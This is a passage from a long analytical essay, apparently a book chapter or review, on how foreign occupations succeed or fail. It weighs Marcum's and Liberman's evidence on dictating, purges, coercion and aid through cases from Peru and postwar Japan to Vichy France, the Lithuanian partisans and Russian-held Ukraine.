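In Marcum's model, the occupier wants something political, such as a new constitution or a piece of land. The politician who delivers it will suffer, perhaps by losing supporters or his office. Marcum calls these losses the costs of compliance, and they rise with the size of the demand. The occupier doesn't know how strongly the politician objects, so he can exaggerate his country's weakness, pretend to share the occupier's aims, or delay in the hope that the occupier will tire of paying for its troops.

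The occupier can respond in three ways.

| Strategy | What the occupier expects | What the elite may decide | How the occupier applies pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominate | The elite will resist if it gets the chance | Very little | Threats, or doing the work itself |
| Accommodate | The elite can come to share its aims | A great deal | Concessions without threats |
| Dictate | It doesn't know what the elite will do | Whether and how to obey a specific order | Rewards for obeying, penalties for refusing |

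The German army practiced domination in the Crimea during the Second World War, letting the local Tatars form committees but giving them no say in politics. Napoleon III of France practiced accommodation in Mexico in 1864, when he handed much of the political authority to the emperor Maximilian and expected him to look after French interests. Marcum's model case of dictating is the Allied occupation of France after 1815, in which the Allies left the king's government in office and made their concessions depend on its conduct.

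He expects dictating to work best because it makes politicians reveal their intentions. Suppose three politicians would lose 20, 50 and 90, in invented units, by obeying an order. The occupier promises a concession worth 10 to anyone who obeys and threatens to remove anyone who refuses, a loss of 60 for each of them. The concession reduces their losses from obeying to 10, 40 and 80. The first two obey because removal would be worse, while the third refuses and can be replaced. If the occupier instead gave the concession in advance, with no threat, all three would have a reason to take it and do nothing. If it carried out the order itself, it would learn nothing about any of them.

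If each of the three officials in the example would lose 100 instead of 60 by losing office, all of them would obey, and the occupier couldn't tell which of them would undo the change after its troops left.

### What the estimates show

Marcum tested the argument on his 134 finished occupations. Controlling for other factors, he estimates a 61 percent chance of success when the occupier dictates and a 28 percent chance when it dominates. Accommodating does no better than dominating and may do slightly worse. The advantage of dictating is statistically significant in all four versions of his model.

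The strategy may not explain all of the 33-percentage-point gap. In Marcum's theory, occupiers dominate when they expect the elite to resist. If they are often right, the territories they dominated were harder to manage from the start. Germany and Japan also ran many of their wartime conquests in ways that fit his description of dominating, and nearly all of those occupations ended because the occupier lost the war. He does not control for that, so some of the apparent failure of dominating may reflect military defeats elsewhere.

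The coding is also uncertain. He read histories of each case and classified the occupier's initial strategy by how much the elite could decide and whether rewards and threats depended on the elite's behaviour. He concedes that the second is harder to establish. Politicians who expect punishment may obey before anyone threatens them, which leaves little in the record to distinguish dictating from accommodating. Knowing the outcome may also have influenced his classifications, as with Edelstein's.

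Marcum also looks at who paid for the occupation. Some occupiers charged the local government for the cost of their troops, some took crops, machinery or raw materials without compensation, and some did both. Occupiers that charged for their troops but did not plunder had a predicted success rate of 52 percent, compared with 37 percent for the rest.

He thinks charging an occupied country for the troops gives the occupier something to bargain with. A government that is paying for foreign troops has a reason to cooperate so that some of them will leave, as the French government did in 1816. An occupier that plunders can't offer the same bargain, because it is after the goods.

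This finding is weaker than the one about strategy. He used the narrower measure, which excludes plunderers, in only one version of the model. In the other three he counted every occupier that charged the territory for its costs, and the result was not statistically significant. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a territory needs a working treasury to pay these charges, and a territory with one is probably easier to occupy.

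### Replacing the people who refuse

Chile's occupation of Peru is an example of this screening. After taking Lima in January 1881, Chile needed a Peruvian government to cede the territory it wanted. When President García Calderón refused to cede it, hoping for American help, the Chileans dissolved his government and later arrested him.

Two former Peruvian generals were meanwhile fighting a guerrilla war in the countryside. In April 1882 another Peruvian, Miguel Iglesias, called publicly for peace on Chile's terms. He was not sympathetic to Chile, but he thought that refusing to give up land only prolonged the occupation. Chile helped bring him to power that December, and its troops defeated the main guerrilla force the following July. The peace agreement gave Chile the nitrate-rich province of Tarapacá permanently and two more provinces for ten years, after which a vote was to decide who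 owned those two.

Iglesias lost power, as Marcum's model predicts. Andrés Cáceres, one of the guerrilla leaders, accused him of arranging Peru's defeat and overthrew him in 1885. Cáceres did not break the agreement, but he could hardly have done so, because Chile already held the land. Chile kept both provinces until 1929 without holding the promised vote. Its army probably did more than the choice of president to make the settlement last. The case also shows how hard it is to classify the strategies, because Chile began with cooperation and turned to threats only when that failed.

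The Soviet Union did something similar, and faster, in northern Korea. When its troops arrived in August 1945, the best-known politician in Pyongyang was the nationalist Cho Man-sik, and the Soviets hoped to use his prestige. Cho wanted wide authority to govern without consulting them. They refused but kept him as the official head of the new administration. In January 1946 they told him to sign a declaration supporting the plan to put Korea under trusteeship. He refused and resigned, and he and many of his supporters were arrested.

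The Soviets then promoted Kim Il Sung. He had also wanted immediate independence, according to Marcum, but he now announced that Korea was not ready for it. Marcum concludes that popularity gives a local leader little protection against an occupier prepared to replace him.

Kim accepted the Soviet terms while his position depended on it, but later, when it no longer did, he became one of the more independent communist leaders. This suggests that the test measured less than it seemed to, since obeying an occupier under pressure may show only that someone is ambitious.

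### Keeping the emperor and the ministries

The American occupation of Japan kept far more of the old government. Edelstein emphasises that keeping the emperor made the occupation easier to accept. Marcum sees the emperor's survival as one half of a bargain that the Americans dictated.

In October 1945 General MacArthur told Prince Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister, that Japan had to revise its constitution. He hoped the Japanese would do it themselves, but added that otherwise "we ourselves are prepared to see that this shall be done". The cabinet set up a committee, which thought the constitution needed only small changes. When a newspaper published a draft in February 1946, the Americans saw that the emperor would keep his powers, and they wrote their own constitution.

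The American draft of Japan's postwar constitution kept the emperor as a symbol but took away his political authority. Japanese ministers tried to soften the draft, first in translation and then in parliament. The Japanese version was vague about who held sovereignty, and the minister responsible for the bill argued that the emperor's relation to his people had not really changed. In July 1946 Colonel Charles Kades, an American official, insisted that the text state plainly that the people held sovereignty. The minister hinted that he would have to resign. Two days after Kades repeated the demand, the main conservative parties introduced the change as their own amendment, which hid the American pressure behind it.

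Both sides worked to keep that pressure secret. In Marcum's account, the ministers feared how voters and rival parties would react if they learned who had written the constitution. Secrecy made it less risky for the ministers to comply, and the Americans could offer it without giving anything up.

Yoshida, by then prime minister, went along with the new constitution partly because, as he later recalled, he thought Japan could change anything it disliked once the Americans had gone. He found that settled matters were hard to reopen, and Japan has never amended the text. This is better evidence for Marcum than Peru is, because the change outlasted the occupation without foreign troops having to enforce it. But much of the Japanese public liked the new constitution from the start, so public support, rather than how the Americans had treated ministers, may have made it hard for them to reverse.

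The Americans also removed about 200,000 people from public life. Roughly four in five were military officers, and only about 1 percent were civil servants. The ministries that ran the country lost few of their staff. Even the army and navy ministries carried on for a while under new names to demobilise their own troops.

The purge did reach the top of politics. Hatoyama Ichirō's party won the most seats in an election, but in May 1946, when he was about to become prime minister, the Americans barred him from office and Yoshida took his place. Marcum found no politician whom the Americans removed for resisting the constitution, but Hatoyama's removal would have reminded other politicians that the Americans could remove them too.

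### Purges in Germany and Iraq

In Germany the Americans began with a much broader purge, known as denazification, and soon had trouble finding replacements. About 8 million Germans had belonged to the Nazi party. Judt reports that 18 of the 21 specialists in Cologne's waterworks office had been Nazis. The city's sewers were broken, so it could not easily do without them.

In March 1946 the Americans handed most of the work of denazification to German tribunals. More than 13 million adults in the American zone filled in a questionnaire about their past, and over 3 million were liable to a hearing. The tribunals tried about 950,000 people. They classed roughly half as "followers", a mild category that usually brought a fine, and fewer than 2,000 as major offenders. Because many tribunals took the easy cases first, some serious offenders' cases were not heard until 1948, when the Americans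 had lost interest and wanted the process finished.

Many of the purged officials then returned. By 1951, according to Judt, 94 percent of judges and prosecutors in Bavaria were former Nazis. This was unjust to the people who had suffered under those judges, but it was convenient for the occupier, because officials who had recently lost their jobs could get them back only by behaving well.

In May 2003 the American-led occupation of Iraq removed many local officials instead of ruling through them. Paul Bremer, its civilian head, dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public employment. He also barred ordinary full members from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs to this policy, known as de-Baathification, run from the tens of thousands to about 100,000. A week later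 Bremer dissolved the army, which left several hundred thousand soldiers without work.

Critics argue that these orders emptied the ministries of people who knew how to run them and gave trained men a reason to fight. Many Iraqis had joined the party to get a job or a promotion, as many Germans had joined the Nazi Party. Bremer later put a committee of Iraqi politicians, led by the former exile Ahmed Chalabi, in charge of the policy on party members, and it applied the rules harshly. By April 2004 Bremer was trying to bring dismissed teachers back.

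In defense of the orders, Bremer argued that the army had already gone home and that recalling it would have alienated the Shia and Kurdish Iraqis whom Saddam had persecuted, and whose leaders the Americans needed. The occupiers faced Robinson's problem of choosing partners, since removing the old officials made enemies of them, but keeping them might have driven away the Shia and Kurdish leaders.

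The German case shows that a broad purge does not always start an insurgency. Huge numbers of Germans lost their posts in 1945 and 1946, and few fought back. But they had been thoroughly defeated, and most could expect a hearing. Japan also lost its whole army without serious resistance, but its civil service remained in place. Iraq lost its army and many senior officials within weeks, when the occupier had too few troops to keep order without them.

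### A government without authority in Haiti

Keeping a local government is of little use if nobody respects it. Edelstein names Haiti as an occupation that failed despite its length, and the Haitian president's career helps explain why.

American marines landed in Haiti in July 1915, after a crowd killed the country's president. The following month, with marines on guard, the legislature elected Philippe Sudre Dartiguenave president. The Americans favoured him because he had agreed to their terms. A treaty put Americans in charge of the customs houses and the budget, and marine officers commanded a new police force. This left Dartiguenave with few jobs to give out and no troops of his own.

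In 1917 Haiti's legislature refused to adopt an American-backed constitution that would let foreigners own land. President Dartiguenave signed an order dissolving the legislature, and the police enforced it. The constitution passed in a popular vote the next year, by an official count of 98,225 to 768. Meanwhile, the police were forcing peasants to build roads, which helped start a rebellion that took the marines about two years to put down.

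Each of these services cost Dartiguenave authority among Haitians, which made him less useful to the Americans. When he resisted them over financial measures in 1920, the American financial adviser stopped his salary. His successor, Louis Borno, cooperated more readily and governed without an elected legislature. In December 1929, after weeks of strikes, marines fired on a crowd and killed at least a dozen people. The United States then allowed elections, and opponents of the occupation won.

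Japan's ministers also took orders from Americans, but they controlled working ministries and could tell the public, with some truth, that they had saved the throne. Dartiguenave had nothing comparable to show for his cooperation.

### The dispute over Vichy France

It is hard to measure whether local rule reduces resistance, because occupiers tend to grant it where they expect little trouble. France seemed to offer a way to avoid this problem. The armistice of June 1940 divided the country along a demarcation line. German forces occupied the north and west, while a French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain, based in Vichy, governed the south-east with much less German supervision.

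Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, compared communes, the smallest French units of local government, on either side of the line between German-occupied and Vichy France. If the line's exact route was arbitrary, neighbouring communes should have differed only in who governed them, so any difference in resistance could be attributed to that. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. Their explanation, which fits what Robinson would have expected, is that groups given authority by the Germans had a stake in keeping the peace, while violence was worse in areas dominated by groups shut out of the regime.

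Kocher and Monteiro (2016) replied in *Lines of Demarcation* that the line's route was not arbitrary. The Germans wanted the main double-track railways, which an army needs to move troops and supplies, and these lay mostly on their side. Among communes within 20 kilometres of the line, those in the German zone were on average 3.6 kilometres from such a railway, compared with 11.7 kilometres in the Vichy zone. Much of the resistance consisted of sabotaging railways, and there was more to sabotage on the German side.

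The table uses Ferwerda and Miller's sabotage counts, which Kocher and Monteiro regrouped by whether a double-track railway crossed the commune. It covers four departments and leaves out communes that the demarcation line cut through.

| Average acts of sabotage per commune | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 1.81 | 2.07 |
| Without one | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Railways made a very large difference, while the zone made almost none. Kocher and Monteiro also ran 50 estimates of the zone's effect on sabotage and armed attacks, using different distances from the line and controlling for railways. The effect was not statistically significant in 45 of them, even by a lenient standard. Chance alone would produce about five significant results out of 50 at that standard, though the estimates overlap too much to count as separate tests.

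In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro raise a second problem with the comparison. Ferwerda and Miller dropped the communes that the line crossed because they could not tell on which side sabotage had happened. That removed 106 of the 119 communes within 2.5 kilometres of the line, the ones a study of this kind relies on most. Kocher and Monteiro conclude more generally that such a natural experiment depends on the quality of the historical research behind it.

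Timing is another difficulty. Most of the armed resistance came after German troops moved into the southern zone in November 1942, when people on both sides of the line were living under German occupation.

The reply seriously weakens the evidence that Vichy's rule reduced resistance near the line, but it doesn't show that co-opting local elites has no effect. Both zones had French mayors, police and civil servants, so the comparison was between more local rule and less. It can't show what would have happened if the Germans had tried to govern France without French officials.

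Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro argue in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* that competition between French political groups, together with the international situation, kept nationalism from turning into wholesale resistance. In 1940 many on the French right saw the defeat as a chance to remake the country without the left, so patriots could support Pétain and believe they were serving France.

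Pétain's reputation may have helped the Germans. Many people revered him for commanding the French army at Verdun in 1916. *Heroes and Villains* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, discusses an economics article which found that places whose regiments had served under him there later produced 7 percent more active collaborators per head than other places. Historians have challenged that result, and even if it is right, the effect is small. Still, the Germans could not have appointed an official of their own with anything like his standing among the French.

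## Occupations held by coercion

Few French people wanted German soldiers in their country, whatever they thought of Pétain. France still worked for the German war effort for four years, and the resistance never came close to driving the Germans out on its own. This suggests that an occupier can get what it wants without the population's acceptance, though acceptance may help.

### Why industrial societies may be easy to exploit

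Liberman makes the fullest argument for this view in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He argues that a ruthless invader can exploit a conquered industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate.

He was arguing against what he called the quagmire view, that nationalism has made modern peoples too costly to rule. Suppose a conquered economy produces 100 units. An occupier that takes 30 percent and spends 5 on troops and police gains 25. If strikes and sabotage halve production and an uprising raises the cost of control to 20, the same 30 percent brings in only 15, and the occupier loses 5.

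Liberman thinks a ruthless occupier can prevent that uprising. Most industrial wealth sits in factories, mines and banks, which are easier to guard than thousands of scattered farms. Unlike farmers, who can hide grain and eat it, city workers depend on wages and rations, so the occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Good roads and telephones help the police reach resisters quickly. Potential recruits to the resistance also know that joining will hardly change the outcome and may well get them shot.

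Liberman defines "pay" narrowly. Brooks (1999) points out in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that this definition leaves out the cost of conquering the territory and other states' responses. Liberman concedes that conquest usually doesn't pay once those are included.

Liberman studied the German occupations of western Europe in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, and Soviet-held eastern Europe. He finds that the conquerors profited in every case except Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation. He attributes both failures to occupiers who were not ruthless enough.

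In Belgium, workers who refused German jobs could live on food from an American-led relief commission. Germany deported about 120,000 Belgian workers from late 1916, but stopped within months after protests abroad. In the Ruhr, where French and Belgian troops had come to collect overdue reparations, the German government paid the miners to strike. This ruined its currency, and it gave up in September 1923. The mine owners then agreed to deliver coal.

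The German army killed more than 5,000 civilians in Belgium in the first months of the war, so "not ruthless enough" is an odd description of it. If researchers judge an occupier's ruthlessness by whether it succeeded, no case could count against the theory.

### What Germany took from France

Some of the best figures on coercive occupation come from German-held France. The armistice of 1940 required France to pay for its own occupation, and Germany set the charge at 20 million Reichsmarks a day, far more than the occupation cost. Germany also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by about 50 percent and brought the charge to 400 million francs a day.

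*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares France's payments to Germany with the size of the French economy. The figures exclude loot and uncompensated requisitions.

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
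| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total equalled 111 percent of France's 1939 output. By comparison, the indemnity France paid after its defeat in 1871 came to 25 percent of a year's output. The GDP figures leave out a large black market, so the true wartime shares were somewhat lower.

Most of this money changed hands without soldiers' involvement. The Bank of France credited a German account with francs, and German buyers used them to pay French firms in the normal way. The Vichy government then tried to hold down inflation by controlling prices and wages, rationing goods and steering savings into government bonds. Arnoult, a French finance official, later remarked that the Germans always paid properly, but with money they had stolen from the French. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments cost the French the equivalent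 of a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years.

Germany also took goods directly. According to Wilson Quarterly (2008), it commandeered 92 percent of France's oil and so much food that adults had to live on 1,500 calories a day. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort by 1943, and that money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs.

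These figures are hard to reconcile with the quagmire view, but they also show how much Germany relied on French ministers, bankers and firms continuing to do their jobs. Germany mainly coerced the French government, which then collected from everyone else.

More brutality did not produce more revenue either. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a review by Alex Danchev, quotes Liberman's finding that west Europeans each contributed far more to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did. Germany treated Poles and Ukrainians much worse. Liberman attributes the difference in contributions partly to the higher productivity of western economies, which is surely right, but killing and starving workers probably reduced output too.

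German control had limits even in the west. Dutch farmers kept perhaps 20 to 25 percent of farm production out of the official count, according to Scherner and White. The French economy shrank quickly under the burden, so Germany could not have kept taking half of its output for long.

### Japan in Korea and Taiwan

Japan's empire is a better test of whether coercion works over decades. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. It meant to keep both, so neither counts as an occupation under Edelstein's definition, but Japan still had to govern people who had not chosen its rule.

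In Taiwan, Japan fought armed resistance for several years. It also adapted an old Chinese system that grouped households in tens and held them responsible for one another's conduct. Neighbours who failed to report a rebel could be punished along with him, so the police learned a great deal with little effort.

In Korea, perhaps a million or more people joined demonstrations for independence in the spring of 1919. Japanese forces killed several hundred of them by the official count and several thousand by Korean counts. Japan then allowed some Korean newspapers and replaced its military police with civilian officers, but it also greatly enlarged the police force. By 1941 there was roughly one police officer for every 400 Koreans. Protests never again reached the scale of 1919 under Japanese rule, and Korean farmers sent more and more rice to Japan while Koreans ate less of it.

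Japan held both territories until it lost the war. Koreans were impatient for independence in 1945, which suggests that decades of effective control had not made most of them accept foreign rule.

### How the Soviet Union defeated the Lithuanian partisans

The Soviet Union faced stronger armed resistance in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It annexed the three countries in 1940, lost them to Germany in 1941 and returned in 1944. Lithuanian partisans then fought it until 1953. *Cold War Lithuania* (Reklaitis, 2007) uses Soviet archives to explain how the partisans lost.

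For the first three years the Soviet methods mostly failed. The authorities staged elections, deported people and sent soldiers to search for partisans. By the winter of 1946–47 the partisans were living on friendly farms in groups of no more than five. They hid their weapons and did farm work by day, then met at night in groups of ten to fifteen to attack. Soldiers without good information could not tell them from farmhands. One Soviet officer reported that the partisans controlled the countryside, where most people lived.

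The security police then concentrated on intelligence. They recruited informers with money and goods. A specialist named Sokolov, who had fought rebels in western Ukraine, organised false partisan bands. His first attempt went badly. Twelve of the eighteen members were thieves, and real partisans noticed that the impostors didn't know the jargon or how to wear the emblems. Sokolov decided to use former partisans instead, many of whom the police could blackmail or tempt with a pardon.

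A false partisan band would stage a gunfight with Soviet troops to win the trust of local farmers. Later, a few members would reappear, claim that the rest were dead, and ask the farmers to put them in touch with other partisans. Once inside a real group, they could call in the army or stay and inform on the group. This made it dangerous for partisans to trust strangers, or even one another. A Lithuanian who had trained with the police told American officers in 1948 that the police also used torture routinely.

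The partisans had never expected to beat the Soviet Union alone. One of their leaders, Juozas Lukša, wrote in 1947 that they had not considered that the Allies might stop fighting before Lithuania was free. Britain and the United States sent some help, but the Soviet police used partisan networks they had taken over to trap the Western-trained agents. Lukša parachuted back into Lithuania in 1950 and died in an ambush the next year.

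### Selective and indiscriminate violence

Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist who studies civil wars, offers one explanation for why the change in Soviet methods worked. He distinguishes selective violence, which punishes people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes them for belonging to a group.

If soldiers burn a village because someone nearby shot at them, the villagers learn that staying out of the resistance won't keep them safe, and some will join it for protection. If the police arrest only people who feed partisans, villagers are safest when they stop helping. But the police then need to know who the helpers are, and neighbours seldom tell them unless the occupier already has enough control to protect informers.

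The mass deportation of March 1949 was mostly indiscriminate. The Soviet authorities removed more than 90,000 people from the three Baltic states, many of them from farming families they had classed as rich. In Estonia, some who escaped hid in the woods and joined the partisans, known as forest brothers. *The Rise of the Forest Brothers Movement in Estonia in 1949* (2021) describes how the movement grew and took revenge on activists who had helped carry out the deportation.

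Later, though, the deportation probably helped the Soviets. It frightened many of the remaining farmers into joining collective farms. Without private farms to feed them, the partisans had to steal their food, which was riskier. It is therefore hard to say how much of the Soviet victory was due to informers and how much to mass terror.

Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Russian shelling in Chechnya also suggests that indiscriminate violence doesn't always backfire. He found that insurgent attacks fell in shelled villages compared with similar villages that had not been shelled.

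Marcum considers the distinction sound in theory but doubts that it matters to an occupied population. He argues that people judge an occupier's intentions by how harshly it treats them and largely ignore its reasons. The Lithuanian case is some evidence against his argument, since the same occupier did much better after it changed its methods. But the partisans were also losing hope of Western help by then, so the change of methods may not fully explain the improvement.

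### Marcum's evidence against coercion

Marcum finds that occupiers who coerced civilians were about 33 percent less likely to succeed, with other factors held constant. This is a relative figure, so a 45 percent chance of success would fall to about 30 percent. Having to fight an insurgency reduced the chance by more than 62 percent.

He counts only large and sustained violence against civilians by the occupier's own forces, with at least the tacit support of its leaders. This includes mass arrest, deportation, forced labour and mass killing, but not curfews or collective fines.

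He gives two reasons why coercion might harm the occupier. Local politicians risk their own future if they cooperate with an occupier who brutalises their people, and civilians who might have stayed neutral begin to resist. In Cilicia, now in southern Turkey, atrocities by troops serving France may have cowed the population in 1918, but reprisals soon followed. Mass arrests and deportations by the French in 1919 deepened local suspicion of their aims.

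The direction of causation is uncertain, because an occupier may turn to coercion when people are already resisting. Marcum acknowledges this and does not try to establish which came first. Part of the effect may reflect the Axis powers' defeat in the Second World War, as with his estimate for dominating.

Liberman and Marcum mostly measure different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Liberman adds up what the occupier extracts while it is in control, whereas Marcum looks only at what it has secured by the end. Germany's occupation of France can therefore be a success for Liberman and a failure for Marcum, even if they agree on the facts.

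An occupier that wants coal or shells needs only acquiescence, and only while its troops are there. If it wants a new constitution to survive its departure, people need a reason to keep it once they are no longer afraid. Sometimes the fear lasts, because the army can come back. Hungarians knew after 1956 what would happen if they tried to leave the Soviet bloc.

The remaining disagreement is between Liberman, who thinks that ruthlessness suppresses resistance, and Marcum, who thinks that coercion creates it. The Baltic evidence suggests that both can happen in the same country, with resistance growing at first and collapsing later.

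### Doubts about Liberman's cases

Brooks agrees that Liberman disproved the assumption that modern peoples always resist effectively, but he questions the sample. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had conquered firmly enough to begin extracting wealth. The peoples who would resist most fiercely are less likely to be among them. Germany found France fairly easy to exploit, but might have had far more trouble with Britain.

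Brooks considers Soviet-held eastern Europe the weakest of the cases. He cites a RAND study that put the cost of the Soviet empire as high as 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, 64 percent of it spent in eastern Europe. In 1988 a report estimating the subsidies to the allies there at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman argues that the allies' own military spending was worth more than the subsidies. Brooks doubts that this spending helped Moscow much, since nobody knew whether Czechoslovak or Hungarian soldiers would fight for the Soviet Union.

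They also interpret the calm in eastern Europe differently. The Soviet Union had to intervene there on a large scale only three times, which Liberman takes as a sign that control required few resources. Brooks replies that people may have stayed quiet because so many Soviet troops were stationed nearby.

Modern economies may also be less worth conquering. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued around 1990 that they depend on free access to information, which an occupier would have to restrict to keep control. Liberman answered that data banks and cameras help the police at least as much as they help dissidents. Brooks finds Liberman's answer persuasive but thinks even an obedient population would produce less under a conqueror. Investors would hesitate to fund risky new ideas if the ruler could confiscate the profits, and the most skilled people would find it easiest to leave.

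### What ended the coercive occupations

| Territory | Did it pay, according to Liberman? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1914–18 | No | Germany lost the war |
| Ruhr, 1923–25 | Not at first | A reparations deal backed by Britain and the United States |
| Western Europe, 1940–45 | Yes | Germany lost the war |
| Korea and Taiwan, to 1945 | Yes | Japan lost the war |
| Eastern Europe, 1945–89 | Yes | Moscow stopped using force to keep communist governments in power |
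| Baltic states, 1944–91 | Not one of his main cases | Mass independence movements and the break-up of the Soviet Union |

The inhabitants did not drive out the occupier by armed force in any of these cases. Liberman writes that if the Allies had not come and the German army had stayed loyal and brutal, occupied Europe "might still be working for the Nazis today".

However, the Allies came partly because of Germany's conquests. Danchev objects that the outside response counts against the gains from conquest, and Liberman himself gives examples. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, and Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia led to war with the United States. A conqueror without strong enemies abroad would not have faced such a response.

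The Soviet cases ended differently. In 1989 Moscow gave up control of eastern Europe without a foreign army forcing it out. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, decided not to send in troops, partly because the empire cost so much. In January 1991 Soviet forces killed fourteen people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, but Moscow did not go on to a full crackdown. The next month, more than 90 percent of those who voted in a Lithuanian poll supported independence.

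Most Lithuanians therefore still did not accept Soviet rule after four decades without serious armed resistance. The Soviet Union could count on them to submit only while its leaders were willing to use force and its soldiers were willing to obey.

### Russian-held Ukraine

Russia now rules a large population by many of the same methods. It has annexed the Ukrainian regions it partly or wholly holds, and its policy there became harsher and more centralised in 2025, according to *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine*, a 2026 commentary from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS.

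Residents of Russian-occupied Ukraine had until 10 September 2025 to take Russian passports or otherwise settle their legal status. Those without a Russian passport can lose access to health care, property and work, and may face deportation. The authorities banned schooling in Ukrainian that month and began to punish families whose children attended Ukrainian classes online. Serving soldiers give teenagers military training. Russia also recruits residents into its army, which the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids.

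Russia is also changing who lives in the parts of Ukraine it occupies, and an occupier has less need to win over inhabitants it is replacing. It confiscates homes that it classes as abandoned and can give them to settlers. A migration policy that President Putin approved in October 2025 encourages Russians to move in, though it also offers incentives for Ukrainians to return. SCEEUS calls the result a systematic population exchange.

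Estimates of how many children Russia has taken vary with the standard of proof. By March 2026, a UN commission had verified the deportation or transfer of more than 1,200 children from five regions. Bring Kids Back UA, a Ukrainian government initiative, estimates at least 20,570.

Surveillance is now more thorough than anything the Soviet police had in 1946. In September 2025 Russia introduced an app called Max in the occupied territories. It combines messaging, banking and public services, and automatically sends data to the state's monitoring system.

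Resistance continues nonetheless. Yellow Ribbon, a non-violent movement formed in April 2022, puts up ribbons, posters and flags. Zla Mavka, which three women founded in Melitopol in 2023, distributes leaflets. Atesh, a partisan group, spies on Russian forces and sabotages infrastructure, mainly in Crimea. In the south, saboteurs have attacked railways and ammunition convoys, and assassins have killed collaborators in Melitopol.

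The Estonian International Centre for Defence and Security judged in March 2026 that the resistance had extended its reach despite the repression. SCEEUS, which supports Ukraine's cause, reports this judgment but gives no number of members or attacks. Outsiders have no good way of knowing how many people are involved, because resistance groups have reasons to exaggerate their successes and Russia has reasons to hide them.

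Everyday compliance doesn't show what people want either. Someone may take a Russian passport to get insulin. Ukrainian law also criminalizes many jobs under the occupation, and critics complain that it treats even firefighters who keep working as collaborators. Residents risk punishment by Russia if they refuse to cooperate and by Ukraine if they cooperate.

Unlike the Lithuanian partisans, the Ukrainian resistance has a friendly army fighting nearby, which is a large advantage. Atesh can send what it learns to Ukrainian forces through a messaging app, whereas the Lithuanians waited years for Western help, and what looked like help was often a trap. If the fighting stops while Russia still controls the occupied territory, the resistance will lose much of that advantage.

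## Reconstruction and prosperity

An occupier can also try to win people over by feeding them, reviving the economy and building things they need. Each might work for a different reason. Relief, such as food and medicine, might prevent unrest among desperate people. Economic growth might lead people to tolerate foreign rule because they have jobs to lose. Visible local projects, such as a school or a water pump, might make people loyal enough to help the occupier against its enemies.

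West Germany and Japan are usually cited as evidence for all three claims because both received American aid, grew rich and became allies, but both were peaceful for years before they were prosperous.

### Hunger and relief

According to *U.S. Occupation Assistance*, a report for the US Congress (Serafino, Tarnoff and Nanto, 2006), American policymakers at first wanted to send Germany and Japan only enough supplies to avert starvation and epidemics. They expected both countries to manage their own recovery. The main relief programme, GARIOA, existed for "the prevention of disease and unrest prejudicial to the occupying forces".

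The table gives American aid in millions of dollars of the time. The German figures for 1951 and 1952 include some military aid.

| Year to June | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 196 | 107 |
| 1947 | 298 | 389 |
| 1948 | 850 | 484 |
| 1949 | 1,258 | 502 |
| 1950 | 733 | 365 |
| 1951 | 653 | 290 |
| 1952 | 310 | 64 |

Germany received only about 11 percent of its aid in the first two years, and Japan about 23 percent, though these were among the hungriest years. In the American and British zones of Germany, the official ration sometimes fell to just over 1,000 calories a day. In the spring of 1947, hundreds of thousands of workers in the Ruhr went on strike over food. Japan's ration was about as low after a disastrous harvest in 1945. On 19 May 1946, some 250,000 people gathered outside the Imperial Palace in Tokyo to demand food. General MacArthur warned the crowds against disorder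 and pressed Washington for more grain.

Hunger caused unrest, and the Americans had reason to think that food would calm it. But the protesters mostly wanted rations, and hardly anyone took up arms against the occupiers. The Soviet Union carried off factories from its own zone of Germany and met no insurgency there either. East Germans rose up only in June 1953, after their government raised work quotas, and Soviet tanks put down the uprising. An occupier with enough troops can evidently keep order for years without being generous.

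Recent evidence from outside occupations suggests that withdrawing aid can increase conflict. In 2025 the United States abruptly shut down USAID, its foreign aid agency. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compared African regions that had relied on the agency to different degrees. Grist reports that the study covered 870 regions and found a 12.3 percent increase in conflict where past funding had been high. According to the University of Chicago, conflict had not been rising faster in those regions during the 11 months before the cuts, and protests and riots were the first to increase afterward. The researchers told Newsday that they had measured only "the effect of a sudden and unexpected disruption". Introducing aid to a place that has never had it may not reduce conflict by a similar amount.

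### Who paid for the occupations

Over seven years, American aid came to $29.3 billion for Germany and $15.2 billion for Japan in 2005 prices. West Germany later repaid a third of what it had received, and Japan repaid $490 million of the $2.2 billion in the table.

These figures leave out what the two countries paid to house and feed the occupying troops. Japan probably paid about twice as much in occupation costs as it received in aid. Any such comparison is rough, because the yen was losing value quickly and had no single exchange rate until 1949.

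Japan probably paid the Americans more than it received from them. But it paid its share in yen, largely for local labour and buildings, and it couldn't buy foreign wheat with yen. The aid still mattered because American dollars paid for imports that Japan could not otherwise have had.

### Currency reform, Marshall aid and the Dodge Line

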